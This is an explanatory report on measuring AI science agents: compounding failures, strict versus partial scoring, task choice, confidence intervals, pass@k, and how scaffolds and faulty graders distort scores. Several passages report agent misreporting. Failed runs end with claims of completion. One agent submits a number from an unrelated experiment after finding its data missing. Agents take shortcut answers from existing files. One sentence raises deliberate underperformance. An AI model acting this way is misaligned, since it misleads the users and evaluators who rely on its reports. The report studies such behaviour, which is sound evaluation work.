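|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.7% | 78% | 81–85% | 55% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 80% | 81–85% | 49% |
| 8 or more | 10.7% | 76% | 81–85% | 38% |

The implied accuracy hardly changes with length, as if the formula described these campaigns well. The measured accuracy tells against that, because with independent and equally hard stages the last answer would be right as often as the first. Lorup built the campaigns so that later stages depend on earlier truths, and made the shared experiment budget too small to investigate each stage from scratch. (The measured figures cover only campaigns that reached the final answer.)

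With maximum effort and a much higher token limit, Flash solved 7 of 14 of the longest campaigns, which implies a success rate of about 92% per stage. At its default settings, it solved 2 of the same 14, which implies 78% per stage. The 10.7% rate comes from a larger set of 252 campaigns, so it is not directly comparable with the 7 of 14. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 7 successes is wide, running from 27% to 73%, or from about 85% to 96% per stage.

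According to Lorup's counts of first errors, Flash got all five answers right in 107 of the 310 five-stage campaigns it finished.

| Stage | Campaigns with no earlier error | First error occurs here | Failure rate per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 310 | 103 | 18% |
| 3 and 4 | 207 | 54 | 14% |
| 5 | 153 | 46 | 30% |

Lorup concludes that errors mostly start early and propagate. About half of the failed campaigns did go wrong in the first two stages, but the failure rate was highest at the last stage.

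Errors were also more common after earlier errors. Flash got the fifth answer right in 70% of the campaigns with no earlier error, and the overall accuracy of 49% implies about 29% in the rest. Wrong answers may have misled the agent at later stages, or some hidden systems may have been hard throughout. The counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The number of stages alone also doesn't explain the low solve rate. In the group-testing family, where the agent looks for contaminated samples, Flash solved 96% of five-stage campaigns. At the same accuracy per stage, it would have solved about 94% of eight-stage campaigns, but it solved 6%. In the eight-stage version, old results disappear from view, and the agent has to decide what to write in a notebook. Lorup also tested GPT-6.1 Sol on still longer campaigns. The model solved all eight in a family about electrical impedance and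 none of eight in a family about inferring rules, while the reference solver solved all sixteen.

### When every requirement must be met

Failures can compound even when the parts of a task don't have to be done in sequence. If an agent must meet twelve requirements to pass, missing any one of them fails the task, whatever order it does the work in.

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 259 science tasks containing 1,134 sub-questions, an average of 4.4 per task, and counted a task as solved only if the agent answered every sub-question correctly. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of the tasks. An agent with about an 82% chance of answering each sub-question correctly, independent of the others, would solve about the same share.

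Its solve rate fell from 58.8% on tasks of up to three steps to 34.6% on tasks of eight or more, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 57.4% to 20.3%. Two agents with similar solve rates on short tasks can therefore have very different solve rates on long ones.

The strict rule has an even larger effect in *FrontierChallenge*, the benchmark of multi-file scientific workflows. One task supplies 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. The agent must outline the open area in each, calculate how fast the cells moved, and compare two groups. It has to submit a working script, two tables, two labeled plots and a report. A pass requires the full set, so an agent with correct numbers but a missing plot would fail.

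GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest pass rate, 20.6%, although they averaged 87.9 and 86.6 out of 100. Passing requires a score of 99.9, which allows only for small variations when the grader averages three verdicts from a language-model judge.

These two results are easy to reconcile. If every task had twelve independent requirements of equal weight and an agent met 87.9% of them, it would complete $0.879^{12}=21\%$ of tasks. The real rubrics differ from task to task, and the pattern varies a good deal between fields:

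| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Materials characterization | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

The field with the highest average score has the lowest pass rate, while life science has the lowest average score but the third-highest pass rate. An average score therefore can't substitute for a pass rate. In the three fields with the lowest pass rates, 85% to 97% of failed submissions fell short on criteria that the language model judged, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. How strictly the model applies those criteria may explain part of the gap.

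An agent can also fail with a correct answer if the benchmark requires evidence for it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differed from ours; for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The researchers told the models only to explore freely and report what they learned, without mentioning altered laws. The models had up to 100 turns and could build their own instruments.

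A run counted as a discovery if the report identified the altered law, including the objects and conditions it applied to, and recorded experiments supported every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra identified the law in 19.0% of runs, and 97.6% of its reports met the evidence requirement. It met both requirements in 16.7% of runs. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports met the evidence requirement, so its discovery rate was zero. The other ten models also scored zero.

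The headline solve rate therefore makes two models look very different although they found almost the same number of laws. Requiring evidence is still reasonable, because a model can guess a law correctly without having discovered it. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports for false or unsupported claims but none from Opus 5, so that model's zero elsewhere does not mean that it habitually invents strange physics. Opus 5 also explored for more than twice as many turns as Astra, and a longer report may contain more claims that can fail the check. The judge was another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, working without human annotation.

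Astra more often failed because its answers were incomplete. In one scene it correctly reported that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but it did not establish how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and added a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing 500 turns did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

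### Partial credit or strict scoring?

A strict pass rate measures how often an agent's result is usable as it stands, while partial credit measures how much of the work the agent did and can show which parts still need attention. A laboratory that wants to hand over a whole analysis needs the strict rate, but if its scientists will finish the work themselves, the partial score may be more informative.

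Strict scoring hides near misses, such as the trials in Autonomous Science Bench that cleared only one of the two gates, and it exaggerates small differences in skill. In the example with twelve requirements, increasing the share the agent meets from 88% to 95% would raise the solve rate from 21% to 54%.

The solve rate also depends on how designers divide the work into tasks. If they split the same twelve requirements into three tasks of four, the agent would complete $0.879^4=60\%$ of tasks instead of 21%, with no change in ability. Strict solve rates are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of requirements per task.

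With partial credit, an agent can collect points for easy items, such as producing a file in the right format, while getting the scientific conclusion wrong. A rule like Wan and Zhu's, which gives zero to any report that misses a core item, reduces this risk. Rubric designers also use judgment to set the weights, so a score of 90 on one rubric may not mean the same as 90 on another.

Nearly finished work is more useful when the user can find what is missing. In *FrontierChallenge*, 641 of the 849 failed runs in Claude Code ended with a message suggesting that the task was complete. A user could not tell from those messages which results needed repair, and would have to check them all.

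## How much do the choice of tasks and the number of attempts decide the score?

Two evaluators who test the same model with the same scaffold, budget and pass rule could still publish different solve rates, because each chooses which tasks to use and how many times to repeat them.

Benchmark developers often cite the number of scientific domains as evidence of variety, but tasks also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. Variety in one of these does not guarantee variety in the others. Twenty problems from ten sciences may all be curve-fitting problems, while problems from a single field can require skills ranging from file handling to causal reasoning.

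### Domains and skills

In *EurekaBench*, an October 2026 benchmark, agents look for the mechanism behind an observation by experimenting in a simulator, then submit an explanation and a program that makes predictions. It has 26 problems in six domains: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry.

The evaluators measure the program's accuracy on held-out data. Two AI judges check whether the mechanism respects basic facts of the field and how many of 306 expert-written questions can be answered from it. The nine questions about Antarctic ice shelves include why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. A combined score counts accuracy and insight but drops to zero if the mechanism violates a basic fact.

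| Model | Combined score | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems where the mechanism violated a basic fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
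| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The human scientists have an advantage on insight, because the designers drew some of the questions from those scientists' own findings.

These averages depend on the mix of domains. In astrophysics, the Claude and GPT models had predictive accuracies of 67% to 70%. If every problem counts equally, Fable 5.1 must have averaged about 40% on the other 19 problems. At those rates, its overall accuracy would have been about 54% if half the problems had come from astrophysics, and about 42% if only two of the 26 had. The one chemistry problem reveals little about chemistry, because we can't tell an agent's skill in the field from its luck with a single problem.

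The comparison between agents also depends on which skill the evaluators count. Fable 5.1 and Astra tie on predictive accuracy, but Fable leads by 13 points on insight, and Astra violates basic facts on fewer problems. In comparisons of two agents on the same problem, excluding ties, the agent with the better predictions had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time.

Changing the instructions can change the skill that a task tests. On two problems, the designers gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance, and the insight part of its combined score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. An agent given the questions only has to investigate them and doesn't have to work out what is worth asking.

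Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, found large differences in skill within a single domain. They broke research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into 43 "scenarios" and collected 1,125 questions, each needing one answer instead of a long episode. On two tasks that are standard work for a chemist, GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones) and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum.

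GPT-5's averages for the four domains were much closer together: 69% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. Different weights therefore change the average across domains very little, but can change the average of the two chemistry skills a great deal:

| What the average covers | Weights | GPT-5's average |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains | Equal | 66% |
| Four domains | By number of questions | 68% |
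| Two chemistry skills | Ten retrosynthesis questions for each NMR question | 79% |
| Two chemistry skills | Equal | 54% |
| Two chemistry skills | Ten NMR questions for each retrosynthesis question | 29% |

A benchmark's score can thus depend on an unreported choice of skills even when its tasks cover four sciences evenly. OpenAI also found that results on LifeSciBench, its set of life-science tasks, vary substantially with the type of task, the workflow and the format of the response.

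Questions and longer projects on the same topic may not test the same skill. Song and colleagues also ran eight projects in which models proposed hypotheses, received results and tried again. The leading models did well on retrosynthesis questions but often produced invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a whole route, and they did not beat traditional software. GPT-4o, an older model, did best among the language models, though newer models may plan routes better. In another project, three models that did poorly on questions about metal complexes found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals.

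The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of two models, even between closely related areas. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compares Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on several biology benchmarks. Opus 5 led by 3.2 points on long analyses of single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell. On long analyses of spatial data, which also record where in the tissue that activity occurs, Opus 5 trailed by 25.0% to 38.9%.

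### Difficulty

A benchmark's average score depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks, even when the domains and skills it tests stay the same. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports that the model scored 90.1% on the questions in BioMysteryBench, the set of biological puzzles described earlier, that human experts had solved and 49.4% on those they had not. The benchmark had 73 questions of the first kind and 17 of the second, so the model's average over all questions was about 82%. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 70%.

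Anthropic had by then removed three solved and six unsolved questions after outside feedback, which complicates comparisons over time. Claude Mythos Preview scored 30% on the original 23 unsolved questions. If it had failed every attempt at the six that were removed, its score on the other 17 would be about 41%. The change in questions could therefore account for up to 11 of the 19 points between Mythos Preview and Opus 5.

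Designers can also lower the average score by picking questions that models get wrong. Song and colleagues took two such questions from each of their 43 scenarios, and the models scored below 12% on this subset, although it covers the same scenarios as the full set.

### Why a thousand instances are not a thousand tasks

Software that generates tasks makes it easy to create a large benchmark, but not necessarily a varied one. A short formula shows what the extra instances add. Suppose that designers draw $N$ tasks at random from a larger body of possible tasks and give an agent $n$ attempts at each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true solve rate from task to task, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of a single attempt around its own task's rate. The standard error of the benchmark score, its typical distance from the agent's solve rate over all possible tasks, is

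$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Nn}}.$$

More attempts per task reduce only the second term. For generated tasks, $N$ is the number of generators and $n$ the number of instances from each. With one generator, the first term stays at $\tau^2$, even with a thousand instances.

The extra instances can also be converted into an equivalent number of independent tasks. If $\rho=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ is the share of the total variance that lies between generators, then $n$ instances from one generator are worth

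$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. At $\rho=0.5$, a thousand instances are worth about two.

An agent's results can differ widely between task generators. In Openhagen Worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol solved every long campaign about electrical impedance but none about inferring rules. A thousand more impedance campaigns would make its impedance score very precise but provide no information about how well it infers rules. Extra instances still help measure a particular skill and prevent memorization.

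### How uncertain is 16 out of 63?

The same reasoning applies when an agent repeats a task. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw or nearly raw single-cell data from five published studies, on subjects such as melanoma, lung tumors and lethal COVID-19. In each of the 21 tasks, the agent must reach a scientific conclusion without a prescribed method, and an attempt passes only if its structured answer is exactly right. Seventeen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task up to three times. The best in the original results, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4%.

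To express the uncertainty, Diks and colleagues used the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{63}}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.091 at $p=0.163$ and 0.119 at $p=0.373$, which in each case equals the distance between $p$ and 0.254. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 16% to 37%.

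This calculation treats the 63 runs as independent attempts with the same chance of success. The counts for individual tasks don't fit that assumption:

| Passes in three attempts | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if every attempt had a 25.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 13 | 8.7 |

Opus 4.8 tended to pass a task repeatedly or not at all, so its second and third attempts added less information than new tasks would have. To account for this, one can average the three attempts at each task and calculate the standard error from the 21 averages. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.364, which gives a standard error of $0.364/\sqrt{21}=0.079$, or 7.9 percentage points. Treating the 63 runs as independent gives only 5.5 points. The runs therefore provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and Wilson's formula with 30 runs gives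 an interval of about 13% to 43%.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the 21 tasks come from only five studies, and an agent that misunderstands a dataset may fail several tasks that use it. Diks and colleagues left the Wilson intervals off their chart because the runs share one set of tasks.

The right standard error depends on what one wants to predict. It is about 3.9 points for the average over another three attempts at the same 21 tasks, because only the variation between attempts matters. A company tracking an agent on its own fixed list of jobs could reasonably use this kind of standard error. A standard error of 7.9 points is closer for a claim about single-cell biology in general, provided that the 21 tasks are typical of the field, because no confidence interval corrects for a biased choice of tasks.

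The formula in the previous section also shows how to allocate a limited number of runs. From the counts in the table, $\tau^2$ is about 0.10 and $\sigma^2$ about 0.095. Unlimited attempts at the same 21 tasks would reduce the standard error from 7.9 to 6.9 points, while one attempt at each of 63 different tasks would reduce it to 5.6 points with no extra runs. But with only one attempt per task, nobody could tell which tasks the agent can solve reliably, and building a new task usually costs far more than running the agent again.

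Some evaluations handle repeated attempts correctly. In the comparison of short and long prompts, Kassis averaged the three runs of each puzzle and then used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws 60 puzzles at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. *EurekaBench* likewise resampled whole problems instead of treating its 306 insight questions as independent evidence. It found that the better predictor had the lower insight score 39.9% of the time, with a 95% interval of 33% to 47%.

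Using the same puzzles for both prompts also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard puzzle lowers both scores and its difficulty partly cancels out of the difference. Two agents with overlapping intervals may therefore still differ reliably, and analyzing the differences task by task can show whether they do.

Error bars on public leaderboards may cover only part of the uncertainty. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranks models by their average score over three full runs and bases its error bars on the spread between those runs. The error bars therefore show how much a score varies when a model repeats the same questions, but not how much it would vary with different questions. On November 5, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%, a difference of four attempts out of 270 per model.

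Opus 5's 3.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on long single-cell analyses is even slimmer. If each model made 63 runs, as in the original study, the lead is two successful runs.

### What no successes can rule out

A score of zero also has an upper limit. If an agent's true solve rate is $p$ and its attempts are independent, it fails all of $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

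$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent fails all 20 of 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its solve rate is 13.9%. An agent that solves one task in eight over the long run could still score zero on a set of 20.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

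The first two rows matter because few agentic benchmarks repeat a task more than five times. Opus 4.8 failed all three attempts at 13 of the single-cell tasks, but three failures at any one task don't rule out a true success rate above one half. The evidence is stronger for five of the 21 tasks, where none of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold succeeded in about 50 attempts per task. Their average success rate on such a task is therefore unlikely to exceed 6%, though a faulty task would also produce no successes.

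### At least once, or every time?

Repeated attempts can also reveal how consistent an agent is, through pass@k (at least one of $k$ attempts passes) and pass^k (all $k$ pass). If an agent made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them passed, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, with $n$ at least $k$. The first formula gives the fraction of groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one pass, and the second gives the fraction in which all $k$ pass. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. For example, if one of five attempts at a task passes, six of the ten groups of three contain that pass, so pass@3 for the task is 60%.

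Putting the observed rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^3$ gives 49%, but this method's estimates are too low on average. The function $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in $p$, so errors in the estimated $p$ lower the average result. The unbiased formula avoids this problem because every group of three attempts is a fair sample of three attempts.

Two agents with the same average can have very different scores on these measures. Suppose that one has a 20% chance of solving every task, while the other always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest:

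| Agent | Average solve rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task one time in five | 20% | $1-0.8^5=67\%$ | $0.2^5=0.03\%$ |
| Always solves the same fifth of the tasks | 20% | 20% | 20% |

One attempt per task is not enough to distinguish these agents. The inconsistent agent is more useful to someone who can easily check each answer and try again. The consistent agent is more useful to someone who knows which tasks it can do and wants to leave it to do them unsupervised. An impossible task or a complete lack of the skill could explain the consistent agent's failures, but not the inconsistent agent's, because it has shown that it can solve every task.

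Diks and colleagues' results show a milder version of this contrast. Using the Pi scaffold, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each passed 6 of 63 runs. GPT-5.4 passed six different tasks once each, while Opus 4.6 passed one task three times, another twice and a third once. GPT-5.4 therefore has a pass@3 of 29% and a pass^3 of zero, compared with 14% and 5% for Opus 4.6.

A high pass@k can mislead if the task allows guessing. An agent that picks at random from four answers has a pass@5 of 76%. Even when guessing is impossible, pass@k relies on the grader to find the right answer among the attempts. A scientist with five conflicting results and no answer key would still have to work out which one was right.

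Anthropic published an analysis of consistency on BioMysteryBench, based on five attempts at each question. Claude Mythos Preview carried out the analysis, and Anthropic's researchers judged that it held up. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Questions that human experts solved | Questions that they did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Of the questions it solved at all, share solved at least four times in five | 86% | 44% |
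| Of the questions it solved at all, share solved only once or twice | 9% | 44% |

On the questions that experts had solved, Opus 4.6 usually succeeded either nearly every time or never. Its successes were much less repeatable on the questions that experts had not solved. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share of reliable solutions fell from 75% on the first group to 22% on the second.

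The 44% is based on very few questions. The set had 23 unsolved questions at the time, and 23.5% of 115 attempts passed. The published percentages fit only if Opus 4.6 solved nine questions at least once, four of them reliably. Its pass@5 on the 23 questions was therefore about 39%, and it reliably solved only 17% of them. If it had reliably solved one more of the nine, the 44% would have been 56%.

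Mythos Preview's analysis says that when a question is solved once in five attempts, the success probably came from a lucky line of reasoning. Guessing could explain an occasional success on some questions, such as which of several files are controls. It is a poor explanation when the agent has to name one altered gene among thousands. In that case, one success in five more likely means that the agent has an approach that works but doesn't always choose it or carry it out correctly.

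## How often does the set-up or the grader cause the failure?

An agent can fail because the software around the model (its scaffold) hinders it, because the task is broken, or because the grader rejects a correct answer. Evaluators can estimate how often this happens by running the same model in another scaffold and checking failed attempts by hand. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published papers, these two steps raised one model's score from 42% to 95%.

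### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

The hardest version of the benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The agent receives a paper's code and data but no script that runs everything. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The developers test models in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare them under the same conditions. In late November 2025, they reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 42% of the tasks.

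The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, where it passed 78% of the tasks. He also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The developers spent three days checking his findings. They regraded eight tasks by hand, accepting the model's answer each time, and removed a ninth that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Sayash Kapoor announced the outcome on December 3, 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

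| Scaffold and grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, after the corrections | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The counts follow from the percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Since 35 and 8 make 43, either one of the regraded tasks or the removed task must already have counted as a pass. The new scaffold reduced failures from 26 to 10, and the corrections reduced them to 2. In the remaining two tasks, the agent had trouble with software dependencies and identifying the relevant results.

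Some of the grading errors came from a formula that allows for random variation. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the 95% prediction interval

$$\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx\bar x\pm 4.97\,s.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean of the three results, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is 4.30 for a sample of three. If the code gives the same result every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only by a rounding error. Other tasks had vague questions with more than one reasonable answer.

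According to Kapoor, many grading errors appear only with capable agents. When the benchmark was new, the best agents passed about 20% of the tasks, and few got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that the developers had not expected. Grading errors therefore probably explain little of the early low scores, but they explain most of the last few failures.

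In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later searched the agents' logs for more faults with a language model and by manual inspection. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks: seven in grading, four that made the task unsolvable, three in the wording of the question and one in the answer key. The faulty key gave the lowest value on a graph's axis when the question asked for the highest.

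They also found 20 tasks, including four of the 15 with errors, in which an agent could get the answer from existing files without reproducing the paper's results. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had an error, a shortcut or both. The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10. The best agent passed all 39 tasks in the new version, so shortcuts alone can't explain the high scores.

### What a failure shows about the model

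Claude Code did not help every model. The table compares scores on the original benchmark before any regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

The older Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but 36 points lower with Claude Code. Each score comes from one run, so chance could explain why Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks after the switch to Claude Code, but it is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.5 solved 16 more. Kapoor says the team is unsure of the cause. He suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

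The effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools, scaffold and budget to bring out what a model can do is called *elicitation*. It makes successes and failures unequal as evidence. If an agent solves a task without a shortcut or a grading mistake, the model can do that task in at least one set-up. If it fails, the evaluators know only that this set-up did not produce a success. In the notation used earlier,

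$$R(M,S_0,B_0,G,T)\le\max_{S,B}R(M,S,B,G,T),$$

so a solve rate measured with one scaffold $S_0$ and budget $B_0$ is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with the best ones. This assumes that the grader is accurate and ignores the luck of a particular run. A model may also underperform deliberately, and its score alone would not reveal this.

The best scaffold for one model can be the worst for another. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in several scaffolds on the corrected benchmark:

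| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own tool | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

The models' reasoning settings also differed in some of these runs, so the scaffold may not explain every difference. But GPT-5.4 ran with the same setting in CORE-Agent and OpenAI's Codex, and its scores differed by 44 points. Someone who tested it only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it could reproduce about half of the papers.

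Opus 4.5 got the same score with CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If we count the best scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both score 100%, which shows that every task is solvable. But choosing the best of several runs also gives the model extra chances, so scaffolds may not account for all the differences.

Sometimes a failure has causes in both the set-up and the model. In one task, the CORE-Agent scaffold's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed that the links were wrong, replaced them and passed.

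Even an update to a scaffold can change the result. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one. In the later version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

Differences this large are not typical. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in a common scaffold and in one from the model's developer. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated a difference of 0.451 between the best and worst models and 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. But the models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the difference between models would have been smaller with only leading ones.

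An average can also hide a large effect on a particular benchmark. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that the choice among four scaffolds changed one model's average reward on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by up to 0.267. A low score from only one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about a model.

### How often a failing grade is wrong

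The most direct way to measure grading errors is to judge a sample of failed attempts again. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* for 150 attempts from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. None of the five is a science benchmark. Two language models reviewed each attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those where the models disagreed.

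The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the failing grades were wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). Of the attempts graded as failures, the agent had completed the task in 10.7%, and the task was broken in 4.7%. Another 3.3% were unclear. One task asked the agent to display the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the answer checker rejected the list.

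The rate varied from none of 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to 5 of 23 on two other benchmarks. The rates for individual benchmarks are imprecise because the samples are so small. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On the 104 attempts that all four judged, the share each called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. These were the harder cases, so the reviewers would probably disagree less on a random sample.

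A modest error rate among failures can change a low score considerably. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts pass, and that the same error rates apply to the 80 failures. About 8.5 of those failures should have been passes, and 3.7 were on broken tasks. The corrected solve rate is

$$\frac{20+8.5}{100-3.7}\approx 30\%.$$

This calculation assumes that all 20 passes were correct. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their study can't show whether that is true.

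### Repairing a software benchmark

Auditors can also examine every task, including those that agents pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and hidden tests grade the result. It repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the total.

That figure is not the share of failures caused by the set-up or the grader, because some of the faults made tasks too easy and a few repairs only improved the wording.

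| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 247 | Too low |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the work or check incidental details | 34 | Mostly too high |
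| Other | 21 | Unclear |

In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions told them to preserve names exactly, so they reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Every configuration failed the original task. Once the instructions said to remove ".app", all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on the task passed.

Their repair procedure made it hard to mistake an omitted requirement for a difficult one. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that language-model auditors had flagged. If an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution had to complete the task from the new text. The team kept the change only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests. They never rewrote an instruction to match a faulty test.

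Of the 27 instruction repairs studied, 18 were to tasks that every agent configuration had failed. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of these tasks. On the full revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and every task was solved by at least one leading system. The models may have seen the projects' code in training, so these scores could partly reflect memory. They still show that every task in the revised benchmark has a solution that the grader accepts.

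### Audits of science benchmarks

Audits of software and computer-use benchmarks give only a rough idea of error rates in science benchmarks, because science tasks may have less fragile software but more debatable answers. For example, the audit of DiscoverPhysics showed that its grader could require one name for a force law when another described it equally well.

The broadest evidence comes from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including ordinary question sets. The model flagged at least one major problem, meaning one that would make the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks and in the same share of the 3,233 science tasks. Most of the problems it flagged in science tasks were in the instructions, and most of the rest were in the grading or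 the answer key.

The auditing model makes mistakes too. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of 56 major findings sampled from 12 leading benchmarks. If the same share of the flagged science tasks were faulty, the rate of faulty tasks would be about 19% instead of 25.7%. The auditing model also misses problems, so the true rate could be higher.

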